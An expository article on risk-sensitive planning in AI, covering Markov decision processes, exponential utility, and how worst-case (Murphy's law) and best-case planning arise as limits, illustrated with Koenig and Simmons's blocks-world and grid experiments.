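# Planners that assume the worst or the best of nature: extreme risk aversion, extreme risk seeking and Murphy's law

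## Planning when an action can turn out in several ways

Planning, in artificial intelligence and operations research, means working out which actions will get an agent (a robot, a program, a person) from its present situation to a goal. In the simplest planning problems, every action has exactly one result, and a plan is a list of steps. Few real actions are this predictable. A gripper may drop what it was holding, or a fallen tree may block a road. Writers on planning use the word *nature* for whatever determines the outcome of the agent's chosen action, whether that is chance, other people's ordinary activities, or just facts the agent doesn't know.

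A planner therefore needs a way to compare actions that could each turn out well or badly. Planners usually average over the outcomes. Two far more extreme approaches are to judge every action by its worst possible outcome, as if nature were an enemy, or by its best, as if nature were a friend. Neither assumption is literally true of grippers and fallen trees, but researchers have built robots, learning programs and a competition-winning planner on one or the other.

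### States, actions and plans

One example in *Utility-Based Planning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) is set in a toy world of coloured blocks with an unreliable gripper. Moving a block on top of another block takes one minute and works one time in ten. Otherwise the gripper drops the block on the table, so moving a block to the table always works. Painting a block takes three minutes and never fails.

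A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the colour of each block and which block stands on which. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and its *outcomes* are the states that may follow. Each outcome has a *transition probability*, here 0.1 and 0.9 for a move onto another block. Each action also has a *cost*, here its duration in minutes. Koenig and Simmons treat costs as negative rewards, so an execution that takes six minutes has a *total reward* of −6, and numbers closer to zero are better. The agent stops when it reaches a *goal* state.

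A *plan*, or *policy*, is a rule that specifies an action for each state the agent might be in. A fixed list of steps is not enough, because the agent cannot know beforehand which state it will be in after the first drop. For example, "Try to put the block on the tower, and if it is lying on the table, try again" is a plan. Its total reward varies between executions. Getting the block onto the tower takes ten minutes on average, but with luck it takes only one.

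*Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012) defines a *Markov decision process* as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards taken together. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, as LaValle (2020) explains in *Model Definition*, a section of his textbook *Planning Algorithms*. A gripper that wore out with use would break this assumption unless the state included its wear. Koenig and Simmons also assume that the planner knows all the probabilities and costs and that these stay the same over time, which are strong assumptions for a real robot.

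### What a gamble is worth

A plan whose total reward is uncertain is a gamble. Liu and Koenig give the example of a choice between a sure $4.5 million and a coin flip that pays $10 million or nothing. Many people would take the sure money, even though the coin flip pays $5 million on average. A planner that maximised the average reward would choose the coin flip for them, and half the time they would get nothing and be extremely unhappy with the planner.

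Utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s, explains the preference for the sure money. A *utility function* turns each amount of reward into a number that expresses how much the agent values it. An agent that accepts a few simple axioms should maximise its *expected utility*, the average of these numbers, rather than its average reward. Liu and Koenig use the function u(w) = −0.9999997^w, where w is the amount in dollars. It puts the utility of nothing at −1, that of $4.5 million at about −0.26 and that of $10 million at about −0.05 (higher is better, even though all the numbers are negative). The coin flip has an expected utility halfway between −1 and −0.05, or −0.525. That is well below −0.26, so the agent takes the sure money. The coin flip scores lower because the utility curve flattens as the amount grows, so the first $4.5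 million add 0.74 to the agent's utility and the next $5.5 million add only 0.21.

This agent would value the coin flip exactly as much as a sure sum of about $2.15 million, which also has a utility of −0.525. That sum is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. An agent is *risk-averse* if its certainty equivalent for a gamble is below the average reward, as it is here, *risk-neutral* if the two are equal, and *risk-seeking* if the certainty equivalent is above the average. With the utility function u(w) = 1.0000003^w, for example, the same coin flip has a certainty equivalent of about $7.85 million, so the agent would turn down a sure $7 million to play. The plan with the highest expected utility always has the highest certainty equivalent too, but certainty equivalents have the advantage of being measured in dollars or minutes.

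An agent that faces the same gamble many times can reasonably plan by average reward, because the ups and downs largely cancel and the average is close to what it actually gets per round. Koenig and Simmons accept this argument for an agent that cares only about its final wealth, but they also give a case where it fails. Suppose that every month an agent picks one of several lotteries that supply its food for that month, and that food spoils within thirty days. A surplus in March can't make up for a shortage in April, so the agent has reason to care about the spread of outcomes no matter how often it plays. The argument from repetition also doesn't apply to a plan that runs only once.

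### Nature as a second player

LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, describes a robot choosing under uncertainty as a player in a game against nature. The robot moves first. Nature then moves, knowing what the robot did, and the two moves together determine the next state. The robot knows which moves nature can make but not which one it will make. So far, "nature" is only a label for everything outside the robot's control, with no assumption about motives.

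A planner's model of nature includes assumptions about how nature chooses its move. LaValle describes two such models in the robot's own words. If the robot can say "I have been observing nature and gathering statistics", it can treat nature's moves as random with known probabilities and plan for the best expected outcome. If it says "I have no idea what nature will do", LaValle considers it reasonable to assume the worst, and even to imagine a spiteful nature that waits for the robot's move and then picks the worst possible outcome. This attitude is humorously called Murphy's law (if anything can go wrong, it will). Koenig and Simmons use the same label but add that an agent that plans this way is wrong about nature, as is one that expects nature's help, since chance determines the outcomes in their blocks world.

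A *nondeterministic domain* is a planning problem that lists the possible outcomes of each action without giving their probabilities. *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025) gives the example of a small harbour where a crew unloads a container and tries to park it. The container ends up in one of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a transit area. The outcome depends on what other ships' crews have been doing, and the planner has no figures on that. Adding probabilities and costs to a nondeterministic domain gives a Markov decision process, as Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2025) define it in *Probabilistic Representation and Acting*.

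In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) say that leaving out probabilities does not mean treating all outcomes as equally likely. A planner given only the gripper's two possible outcomes, the block on the tower or the block on the table, would put the chance of success at one half if it assumed even odds, but the gripper succeeds only one time in ten. Their reasons for leaving probabilities out include missing data and the fact that, in safety-critical work, a rare outcome can matter as much as a common one. Aircraft designers, for example, have to deal with a failure of the power distribution however unlikely they think it is.

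A drawback of a nondeterministic model is that it ignores any statistics available about nature. LaValle points out that sound statistics allow better-informed decisions. Still, a planner can determine a good deal without them. In one of LaValle's examples, an agent starts at 100 on the number line and wants to reach −1, 0 or 1. At each step it moves two places to the left, and nature adds a push of at most one place in either direction. The agent therefore advances by one, two or three places each time. It cannot jump over a target three places wide, so it is certain to arrive within a hundred steps whatever nature does. If the agent instead moves only one place at a time and nature can push it by up to two, nature can drive it backwards forever, and no plan guarantees arrival. But if the five possible pushes are known to be equally likely, the agent has some chance of arriving, and a planner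 can look for the plan that maximizes that chance.

### Average, worst and best

All of this comes together in the calculation of how good a state is. Write V(s) for the value of state s, the total reward that the agent can count on from there if it acts well. Write r(s,a,s′) for the reward, usually negative, when action a leads from s to s′, and p(s′|s,a) for the probability that it does. A goal state has value zero. What "count on" means depends on the planner, and there are three versions:

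```
average:   V(s) = max_a  Σ_s′  p(s′|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]
worst:     V(s) = max_a  min_s′  [ r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]
best:      V(s) = max_a  max_s′  [ r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]
```

In each line, the agent picks the action with the highest value (the "max" over a). The lines differ only in how they treat the outcomes s′ that can follow that action. The average weights their values by their probabilities. The worst-case line takes the lowest value, and planning with it is called *max-min planning*, or *minimax* when the planner minimises costs. Its one-shot form is the statistician Abraham Wald's rule for decisions under uncertainty. The best-case line takes the highest value, and planning with it is called *max-max planning*.

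The equations are recursive, with V on both sides, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that may come next. LaValle derives the worst-case version in *Nondeterministic case* (2020) for plans with a fixed number of steps. He starts by writing out the whole game, in which the agent and nature take turns choosing until the last step. Later choices cannot change the cost of the first step, so he separates that cost from the rest, which is the same game with one step fewer. A planner can therefore start at the end, where the values are known, and work backwards one step at a time. In *Probabilistic case* (2020), he repeats the argument with an average in place of nature's choice.

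A small problem with the two actions from the blocks world illustrates the equations. A tower has a black block on top and needs a white one. The agent can paint the black block white, which takes three minutes and always works, or try to put a white block on top of it, which takes one minute but can fail. We assume that a dropped block rolls out of reach, so the agent then has to paint.

The calculation works backward from the end, as LaValle's does. Once the white block has rolled away, only painting is left, and that state is worth −3 under all three equations. Painting from the start is also worth −3. Moving gives −1 if the gripper holds and −1 − 3 = −4 if it does not. The gripper succeeds one time in ten, so the average for moving is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.7. The table also includes a better gripper that works half the time.

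| How the planner values an action | Painting | Moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, gripper works 1 time in 10 | −3 | −3.7 | paint |
| Average, gripper works 1 time in 2 | −3 | −2.5 | move |
| Worst outcome, either gripper | −3 | −4 | paint |
| Best outcome, either gripper | −3 | −1 | move |

A planner that averages switches from painting to moving once the gripper works more than one time in three. The max-min planner keeps painting even if the gripper fails only once in a million attempts, and the max-max planner keeps reaching for the white block even if the gripper succeeds only once in a million. The probability of a possible outcome doesn't affect either planner's choice, so both can plan in a nondeterministic domain, where the average equation can't be used because there are no probabilities to put into it.

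Over many steps, the worst and best cases both become very unlikely. If each step of a ten-step plan goes wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, all ten go wrong in one execution out of ten billion. A max-min planner judges the plan by that execution. A max-max planner makes the opposite mistake when it allows three minutes for three moves in a row with the original gripper, which all succeed only once in a thousand attempts.

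Although neither rule includes a utility function, Koenig and Simmons showed that both are limits of planning with exponential utility functions, the kind used in the example of the $10 million coin flip. The worst-case equation is the limit as risk aversion grows ever stronger, and the best-case equation is the limit as risk seeking does.

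## One parameter from an enemy to a friend: Koenig and Simmons's planner of 1993

When Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University published *Utility-Based Planning* in November 1993, most planners for uncertain domains either minimised the average cost or maximised the chance of reaching the goal. A few researchers, among them Matthias Heger, Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson, had recently studied agents that expect the worst. Koenig and Simmons wanted a single number, the risk parameter γ, to cover the whole range from nature as an enemy to nature as a friend. They also hoped to rewrite the planning problem so that an existing planner could solve it.

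### Why replacing each cost by its utility fails

The obvious way to rewrite the problem, replacing only the costs with their utilities, usually fails because the utility of a sum of costs is not the sum of their utilities. Koenig and Simmons suspected that researchers had neglected risk because they assumed this replacement would work.

Their counterexample uses the utility function u(c) = −√(−c), where c is a total reward and therefore negative. A risk-seeking agent with this function reaches a state where it has to choose between two lotteries. Lottery A gives a reward of −0.48 for sure. Lottery B gives −0.10 or −1.00 with equal probability, which is −0.55 on average. The agent has already accumulated either −0.10 or −1.00 on the way to this state, and its utility depends on the total reward, including the lottery's.

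| Already paid | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −√0.58 = −0.762 | −(√0.20 + √1.10)/2 = −0.748 | B |
| 1.00 | −√1.48 = −1.217 | −(√1.10 + √2.00)/2 = −1.232 | A |

So the better lottery depends on the cost the agent has already incurred. A planner that only replaces each cost with its utility compares −√0.48 = −0.693 for A with −(√0.10 + √1.00)/2 = −0.658 for B. It always picks B, which is a mistake if the agent has already incurred a cost of 1.00.

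The agent becomes less risk-seeking as its costs grow. The economist John Pratt, in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964, reprinted 2013), introduced a measure of risk aversion towards small gambles. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, write it as −u″(w)/u′(w), which compares the bend of the utility curve at wealth w with its slope. The measure is positive for risk aversion and negative for risk seeking. For the square-root function, it is −5 after a cost of 0.10 but only −0.5 after a cost of 1.00. The curve is straighter at higher costs, and an agent with a perfectly straight curve would be risk-neutral and choose A.

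This makes planning harder, because working backwards from the goal relies on each state having one value and one best action, however the agent arrived. Otherwise, the planner has to treat every route to a state separately, and the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Thirty stages in a row, with two ways through each, give about a billion routes. A planner can reduce the work by looking only a few steps ahead, but then its success depends heavily on the structure of the problem.

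Another remedy is to make the money or time already spent part of the state. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that an ordinary decision process with this larger state space can handle a wide range of utility functions. Liu and Koenig, in *Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions*, used this approach for utility functions under which growing wealth reverses a preference between two gambles at most once. Their planner computes a function for each state that gives a value for every level of wealth. They found this practical on a blocks world, though it takes much more work than computing one number per state.

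### The delta property

Koenig and Simmons instead restricted the utility functions. They built on *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972), which showed how to maximise certainty equivalents in Markov decision processes when the agent's attitude to risk is constant. Howard and Matheson's condition is the *delta property*: if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, the lottery's certainty equivalent rises by that amount too. For example, adding $100 to both outcomes of a coin flip makes the flip worth exactly $100 more to the agent.

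Exponential utility has this property. Write E for the average over outcomes, X for the uncertain reward and w for the amount added to it. Undoing the utility function with a logarithm gives the certainty equivalent:

```
certainty equivalent of X       =  log_γ E[ γ^X ]

certainty equivalent of X + w   =  log_γ E[ γ^(X+w) ]
                                =  log_γ ( γ^w · E[ γ^X ] )
                                =  w + log_γ E[ γ^X ]
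```

The same derivation holds for a risk-averse agent, with γ below 1, because the minus sign in −γ^c cancels. If the agent has already paid 1.00, the certainty equivalents of all its options drop by 1.00 and their order stays the same, so the planner can ignore past costs. Pratt's measure is −ln γ everywhere for an exponential utility function. The only other utility functions with the delta property are linear, and they describe risk-neutral agents.

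The restriction rules out some ordinary behaviour. Pratt's paper also discusses decreasing risk aversion, as when someone who would refuse a $1,000 bet while poor accepts it once rich. An agent with exponential utility would make the same choice about the bet at any level of wealth.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no planner could keep the efficiency without the restriction, at least for plans with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Among criteria that vary continuously with the probability distribution of the total reward, the average and the exponential utilities are the only ones a planner can optimise exactly by working backwards, even if it keeps track of the full distribution at each state. Exact optimisation by this method requires, among other things, that the choice between two actions not depend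 on the reward already collected.

The worst and best outcomes are not continuous in this sense. Adding an outcome with a one-in-a-billion probability barely changes the distribution but can change its worst value enormously. Max-min and max-max values are limits of the exponential family, and planners can compute them backwards, as in the equations for the worst and best cases, without contradicting the theorem because they are not continuous.

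Many planners discount later costs, multiplying the cost of each successive period by a further factor β below 1. For an agent with exponential utility, this amounts to multiplying ln γ by β every period, so the agent drifts towards risk neutrality. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the best plan may then change over time even though the domain does not. Their algorithms find plans that are as close to the best as desired and that stop changing after an initial stretch. Koenig and Simmons avoid this problem because they add up costs without discounting.

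Howard and Matheson's theory for processes that never end assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other under any plan. An agent that stops at a goal violates this assumption, so Koenig and Simmons also had to check which parts of the theory still hold.

### Turning costs into a risk of breakdown

Take a plan for a risk-seeking agent, and let every goal state have reward zero. Reaching a goal then has utility γ^0 = 1. Rewards add up in the exponent, so their utilities multiply, and the expected utility u(s) of any other state under the plan is

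```
u(s) = Σ_s′  p(s′|s,a) · γ^r(s,a,s′) · u(s′)
```

Without the factor γ^r, this would be the equation for the probability of reaching the goal, since the chance of success from a state is the average of the chances from the states that may follow. The reward r is negative and γ is above 1, so the factor lies between 0 and 1. The products p·γ^r behave like probabilities, except that they add up to less than one. Koenig and Simmons assign the missing probability to an added dead-end state with utility zero. Every action in the new problem has zero reward, and the expected utility of a plan in the original problem equals its probability of reaching the goal in the new one.

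At γ = 2, for example, an action that takes one minute has its probabilities halved. The gripper's chances of success and failure fall from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.05 and 0.45, and the remaining 0.5 is the chance of reaching the dead end. Painting takes three minutes, so its probability falls from 1 to 1/8, and the chance of reaching the dead end is 7/8.

A risk-seeking agent plans as if it were a machine that had to finish before breaking down for good, which happens with probability 1 − 1/γ in every minute of work. At γ = 2, the machine has an even chance of surviving each minute and completes a six-minute plan one time in 64. As γ rises, the machine becomes very unlikely to finish unless it is quick, so the agent gives more weight to the fastest possible execution and less to what happens if the plan takes longer.

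The earlier problem, in which a black block must be painted white or covered by a white one, shows the effect. At γ = 2, painting has a value of 0.125. Moving the white block has a value of 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.125 = 0.106, where the second term covers the case in which the block rolls away and the agent still has to paint. So a mildly risk-seeking agent paints. At γ = 3, painting has a value of 0.037 and moving has a value of 0.044, so the agent tries to move the white block.

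A risk-seeking agent may even accept a chance of never reaching the goal. Koenig and Simmons compare an action that always reaches the goal in three minutes with one that has an even chance of reaching it in one minute and otherwise never does. At γ = 2 the first action has utility 1/8 and the second 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the agent chooses the second. They do not consider this irrational, and mention a robot contest where it could be the right attitude. A designer who wants to prevent such choices can remove the states from which the goal cannot be reached before planning starts. The best plan is then certain to reach the goal eventually.

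The practical gain was that existing planners could solve the rewritten problem. The key result of *How to Make Reactive Planners Risk-Sensitive* (Koenig and Simmons, 1994) is that any reactive planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal can plan for a risk-seeking agent without modification. It doesn't have to find the best plan, since a plan with a higher probability of success in the rewritten problem also has a higher expected utility in the original. Rewriting the problem takes time proportional to its size. The planner does have to handle problems in which no plan is certain to succeed, because every action in the rewritten problem can lead to the dead end.

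For a risk-averse agent, however, γ is below 1 and the factor γ^r is greater than 1, so the products add up to more than one and are no longer probabilities. At γ = 0.5, the move's probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.2 and 1.8. Standard numerical methods for Markov decision processes still work with some adjustments for plans with loops, but a planner that requires probabilities cannot use these values.

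### The limits at both ends

Suppose a plan yields total reward c_i with probability p_i. Koenig and Simmons prove the limit for extreme risk seeking by trapping the certainty equivalent between two bounds. They start with the expected utility:

```
max_i p_i γ^(c_i)   ≤   Σ_i p_i γ^(c_i)   ≤   γ^(max c_i)
```

The inequality on the left holds because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term. The one on the right holds because no term γ^(c_i) exceeds γ^(max c_i), and the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms to base γ turns the middle expression into the certainty equivalent and keeps the order, since γ is greater than 1:

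```
max_i ( c_i + log_γ p_i )   ≤   certainty equivalent   ≤   max_i c_i
```

log_γ p_i equals ln p_i / ln γ. The numerator is fixed and the denominator grows without limit as γ does, so the fraction goes to zero and both bounds converge to max c_i, the best possible total reward.

For a risk-averse agent, γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ^c is largest for the *worst* reward. The expected value of γ^c therefore lies between max p_i γ^(c_i) and γ^(min c_i). Logarithms to a base below 1 reverse the order, which gives

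```
min_i c_i   ≤   certainty equivalent   ≤   min_i ( c_i + |ln p_i| / |ln γ| )
```

As γ goes to 0, |ln γ| grows without limit, the fraction vanishes, and the certainty equivalent approaches the worst possible total reward.

As γ approaches 1 from either side, the certainty equivalent approaches the average. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) give a closer approximation near γ = 1, the average plus half of ln γ times the variance. A slightly risk-seeking agent thus adds a small bonus for variance, and a slightly risk-averse one subtracts a small penalty. Other researchers had already proposed ranking plans by the average plus or minus a fraction of the variance, which is roughly what exponential utility does when the attitude to risk is weak.

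The bounds also show how fast the probabilities lose their influence as γ grows. When γ is large, an agent values a lucky outcome of probability p at about its full reward minus |ln p| / ln γ. This reduction is less than one minute only if γ is greater than 1/p, so γ must be above 10 for a chance of one in ten and above a million for a chance of one in a million. At any finite γ, a sufficiently unlikely lucky outcome still has very little value.

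Take an agent that can either pay a cost of 6 for sure or accept a gamble that costs 3 with probability 0.1 and 20 with probability 0.9. At γ = 2, the gamble's expected utility is 0.1 × 2^(−3) + 0.9 × 2^(−20), or about 0.0125, and the logarithm of that to base 2 is −6.32. Other values of γ give the following:

| γ | ln γ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −19.98 | sure cost |
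| 0.5 | −0.69 | −19.85 | sure cost |
| 1 (average) | 0 | −18.30 | sure cost |
| 2 | 0.69 | −6.32 | sure cost |
| e ≈ 2.72 | 1 | −5.30 | gamble |
| 10 | 2.30 | −4.00 | gamble |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −3.33 | gamble |

The agent switches to the gamble at a γ of about 2.15. The certainty equivalent changes steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 2 because the factor 2^(−20) makes the worse outcome almost irrelevant, even though it happens nine times out of ten. Above γ = 2, the certainty equivalent practically equals −3 minus the markdown, and it approaches −3 slowly.

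On the risk-averse side, the gamble is already close to its worst value at γ = 0.5, but only because the bad outcome is so likely. If the cost of 20 had a probability of one in a million and the cost were otherwise 3, the certainty equivalent would be −3.18 at γ = 0.5, −14 at γ = 0.1 and −17 at γ = 0.01. A max-min planner would value the gamble at −20. A disaster's probability therefore still matters a great deal to a wide range of quite cautious agents.

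For a plan with several steps, the planner can apply the same formula at each step. The value of a state, measured as a certainty equivalent, is then

```
V(s) = max_a  log_γ  Σ_s′  p(s′|s,a) · γ^( r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) )
```

By the argument just given, the expression after max_a approaches the best outcome's value as γ goes to infinity, the worst outcome's value as γ goes to 0, and the ordinary average as γ goes to 1. These limits give the equations for the best, worst and average cases. If a problem has a fixed number of steps, a planner works back from the last one, so the limits carry over from each step to the one before it.

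Koenig and Simmons define an extremely risk-seeking agent as one that "assumes (wrongly) that nature helps it as much as it can". They also apply the word "wrongly" to the extremely risk-averse agent, which "believes in Murphy's law" and expects harm.

In the limit argument, the planner uses the correct probabilities at every finite γ, and only the agent's taste for risk changes. An agent that is averse enough to risk can therefore know that nature is indifferent and still choose the plan that would be best against an enemy. We couldn't tell from its choices whether it was mistaken about nature or just very averse to risk.

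Some designers adopted Murphy's law on purpose. In *Planning for Murphy's Law*, Musliner and Krebsbach (1996) recommend planning for anything bad that can happen, and report that detailed measures of uncertainty were relatively unimportant in mission-critical domains. Their advice concerns where precision is worth the effort, and doesn't assume that nature is hostile.

### Four plans for the blocks world

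Koenig and Simmons tested their method on a blocks world with 162 states, using the unreliable gripper and the slow but dependable paint. Seven of the states are equally good goals. They used *policy iteration*, which starts from any plan, computes the value of every state under it, changes each action that could be improved, and repeats until nothing changes. It typically took about five rounds. *Risk-Sensitive Planning with Probabilistic Decision Graphs* (Koenig and Simmons, 1994) also demonstrates the method on a blocks world and presents it with a graphical notation for planning problems.

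They discuss four plans in detail:

| Plan | Average total reward | Best plan for |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.00 | ln γ up to 0.93 |
| B | −13.00 | never ahead of the others |
| C | −19.30 | ln γ from 0.94 to 4.58 |
| D | −21.00 | ln γ from 4.59 upwards |

The ranges hold against all possible plans, not only these four. Plan A always takes six minutes, so its certainty equivalent is −6 whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Plans C and D take more than three times as long on average, but with luck they take only three minutes.

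The numbers fit a simple reading of the plans. Plan A paints two blocks. Plan B replaces one of these paint jobs with stacking, so it takes an average of 3 minutes for painting plus 10 for stacking, or 13 minutes. Plan D puts a block on the table and then makes two stacking moves, repeating each until it works, which takes 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 minutes on average. Plan C starts by trying to stack one block on another. If that works, the agent needs one paint job. If the block falls on the table, the agent continues as in plan D, so the average for plan C is 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.3 minutes.

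This reading also explains why the agent changes plans where it does. Let q be the expected utility of trying to stack a block until it works. Each attempt either succeeds, with a rewritten probability of 0.1/γ, or leaves the agent where it was, with a rewritten probability of 0.9/γ. So q = 0.1/γ + (0.9/γ)·q, which gives q = 0.1/(γ − 0.9). Painting has utility γ^(−3). The two are equal at γ = 2.54, where ln γ is 0.93, and this is where plan A stops being the best plan. An agent with this γ is indifferent between three minutes of painting and stacking that takes ten minutes on average but could finish in one.

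The change from plan C to plan D depends on much smaller probabilities. Plan D finishes in three minutes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. Plan C does so with probability 0.9 percent, since its opening move must *fail* for it to finish that quickly, but it also has a 10 percent chance of finishing in exactly four minutes. To prefer plan D, an agent must value an extra 0.1 percentage points of chance of finishing in three minutes more than a 10 percent chance of finishing in four. This requires one minute to change the utility by a factor of about 100. The exact calculation gives γ = 98, or ln γ = 4.59, which agrees with the experiment.

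A max-max planner would rank C and D equally, because both take three minutes at best. Koenig and Simmons therefore count both plans as optimal for an extremely risk-seeking agent, although plan D is strictly better at every finite γ above 98. The limit is a good approximation of a plan's *value* for an agent with a very large γ, but it can rank two plans equally when such an agent would still prefer one. Even at ln γ = 10, where γ is about 22,000, plan D's certainty equivalent is about −3.46, compared with −3 in the limit.

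A risk-averse agent always chooses plan A, because it values a gamble below its average, and plan A has the best average and no risk. The certainty equivalents of B, C and D fall quickly as γ drops and reach minus infinity at around ln γ = −0.11, because these plans involve repeated attempts. In this blocks world, the average-case and worst-case planners choose the same plan, and the choice changes only on the risk-seeking side. This result depends on the particular action times and probabilities. If the safe plan took longer on average than a risky one, the choice would also change on the risk-averse side.

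### A short path beside one-way slopes

The other experiment varies how reliably an agent moves around a grid with walls. The agent moves one square per minute, up, down, left or right. Some of the walls are one-way, like a steep slope that the agent can slide down but not climb. A number x between 0 and 1 sets how often a move goes ninety degrees astray. At x = 1 every move succeeds. At x = 0 the intended direction and the two sideways ones are equally likely. At x = 0.5 a move succeeds with probability 0.6 and goes astray to each side with probability 0.2.

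Two paths lead to the goal. If nothing goes wrong, path A takes 15 minutes and path B takes 13, but B runs along one-way walls, and an agent that slips over one has to retrace part of its path. If all moves succeed, every agent prefers B, whatever its attitude to risk. When moves can fail, an agent takes B only if x is above a threshold, and Koenig and Simmons plotted how this threshold depends on γ.

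The threshold falls as the agent becomes more risk-seeking, and it approaches zero as γ goes to infinity. An extremely risk-seeking agent therefore takes path B however erratic its moves are, because it considers only the best case, in which path B takes 13 minutes and the other path takes 15.

### Choosing a value for γ

Anyone using this planner still has to choose γ, and few people could say whether their own ln γ is 0.5 or 5. One option is to limit the parameter to a small interval, as *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (2024) does with the risk factor of a planner inspired by Koenig and Simmons's work.

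Marthe, Bounan and colleagues avoid the choice by computing the best plan for *every* value. They prove that, for plans with a fixed number of steps, the best plan changes at only finitely many values of ln γ, called breakpoints. The switches at 0.93 and 4.59 in the blocks world are an early example. Below the lowest breakpoint, one plan remains best however extreme the agent becomes, and the same holds above the highest. In domains with randomly drawn rewards and probabilities, each breakpoint almost always changes the action in just one state at one time step. Their algorithm uses the gap between the best action and the runner-up to calculate how far it can jump without missing a breakpoint. In one test, it took up to fifteen times fewer evaluations than a regular grid of values.

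A user who has the full list of plans can choose among them by a criterion that is easier to understand, such as the probability of a very bad result. Marthe and colleagues tried this with a simulated shop that has room for ten items and faces random demand over ten periods. The risk-neutral and risk-averse values of γ produced 20 different best plans. The risk-neutral plan earned at most a quarter of the best average profit about once in 9,000 runs, while the plan least likely to earn so little did so about once in 79,000 runs.

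A plan whose actions also depend on the profit so far can lower the figure to about once in 1.6 million runs. None of the 20 plans takes that profit into account, because under exponential utility the best action doesn't depend on what the agent has already earned. This makes planning efficient, but in the shop it leaves the risk of a very bad result about twenty times higher than it could be. In a simulated walk along a cliff, where the reward comes mostly from reaching the goal, the gap can become insignificant.

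## Plans that may never finish: the two-block stacking problem

The proofs that exponential utility turns into worst-case or best-case planning are simplest for plans with a fixed number of steps. But an agent that repeats a failed action until it works may need any number of steps. With the unreliable gripper, stacking one block on another could take a minute or, with bad luck, a week. The possibility that a plan never finishes causes problems near both extremes of risk attitude.

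### The value of trying again

Koenig and Simmons work through the smallest case. Two blocks lie on a table, and the agent's goal is to put one on top of the other. Each attempt takes a minute and fails with probability p. A failure leaves the block on the table, and the agent tries again.

The agent succeeds on attempt n with probability p^(n−1)·(1−p), and its total reward is then −n. For a risk-averse agent with utility −γ^c, the expected utility of the plan is

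```
u  =  Σ_n  p^(n−1) · (1−p) · ( −γ^(−n) )            n = 1, 2, 3, …

   =  −(1−p)/γ · [ 1 + p/γ + (p/γ)² + (p/γ)³ + … ]

   =  −(1−p)/(γ−p)     if p is below γ
   =  −∞               otherwise
```

Each further failure multiplies the probability by p and the harm by 1/γ. If p is below γ, the probability shrinks faster than the harm grows, and the sum is finite. Otherwise the terms never get smaller and the sum has no limit. For γ = 0.5, the values are:

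| Chance of failure p | Average time in minutes | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −1.17 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | −2.58 |
| 0.49 | 1.96 | −5.67 |
| 0.499 | 2.00 | −8.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | −∞ |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | −∞ |

Nothing special happens to the average time at p = 0.5, but the certainty equivalent drops to minus infinity.

The sum at p = 0.5 is the same as in the St. Petersburg paradox, which Koenig and Simmons use to introduce utility theory. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. Every possible n adds one dollar to the average prize, which is therefore infinite, yet most people would pay only about ten dollars to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained that people average the pleasure money gives them, which grows more slowly than the money and has a finite average. Utility has the opposite effect in the stacking problem, where the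 average time is only two minutes but the average harm is infinite because the agent's utility function doubles the harm with every extra minute.

The breakdown can occur even when an agent is only moderately risk-averse. With the original gripper, p is 0.9, so it happens at γ = 0.9. An agent with this γ values an even chance of losing no time or ten minutes at −6.3, not far below the average of −5. Yet it values stacking, which takes ten minutes on average, at minus infinity. Plans B, C and D from the blocks world therefore have finite values only for γ above 0.9. At γ = 0.91, stacking a block is worth −24.4, and plan B, which adds three minutes of painting, is worth −27.4. Control engineers know of a similar breakdown at a critical level of risk aversion.

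γ eventually drops below any positive failure probability as it approaches 0. A max-min planner therefore values the retry plan at minus infinity even if the gripper fails only once in a million attempts. In the tower example, moving had a finite worst case only because the agent could not retry.

### Plans the agent cannot compare

Suppose the agent with γ = 0.5 can choose between a gripper that fails 60 percent of the time and one that fails 90 percent. The first takes 2.5 minutes on average and the second takes ten. Both have a value of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. But Koenig and Simmons point out that it should clearly choose the more reliable one.

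Liu and Koenig give an even plainer case with two plans. Under both, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, but an attempt costs 1 under the first plan and 2 under the second. The first plan therefore costs half as much for any given number of attempts. At γ = 0.5 both plans are worth minus infinity, so both count as optimal. The agent also cannot distinguish either plan from one that never reaches the goal, even though both are certain to reach it eventually.

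The grippers can be compared again if the agent gives up after a fixed number of failed attempts. With a limit of 100, the gripper that fails 60 percent of the time is worth −28.6 and the less reliable one is worth −85.1. This ranking is correct, but the values depend mainly on the limit. With a limit of 200, they are −54.9 and −169.9. The more reliable gripper fails 100 times in a row less than once in 10^22 executions, but executions almost that unlikely determine its value.

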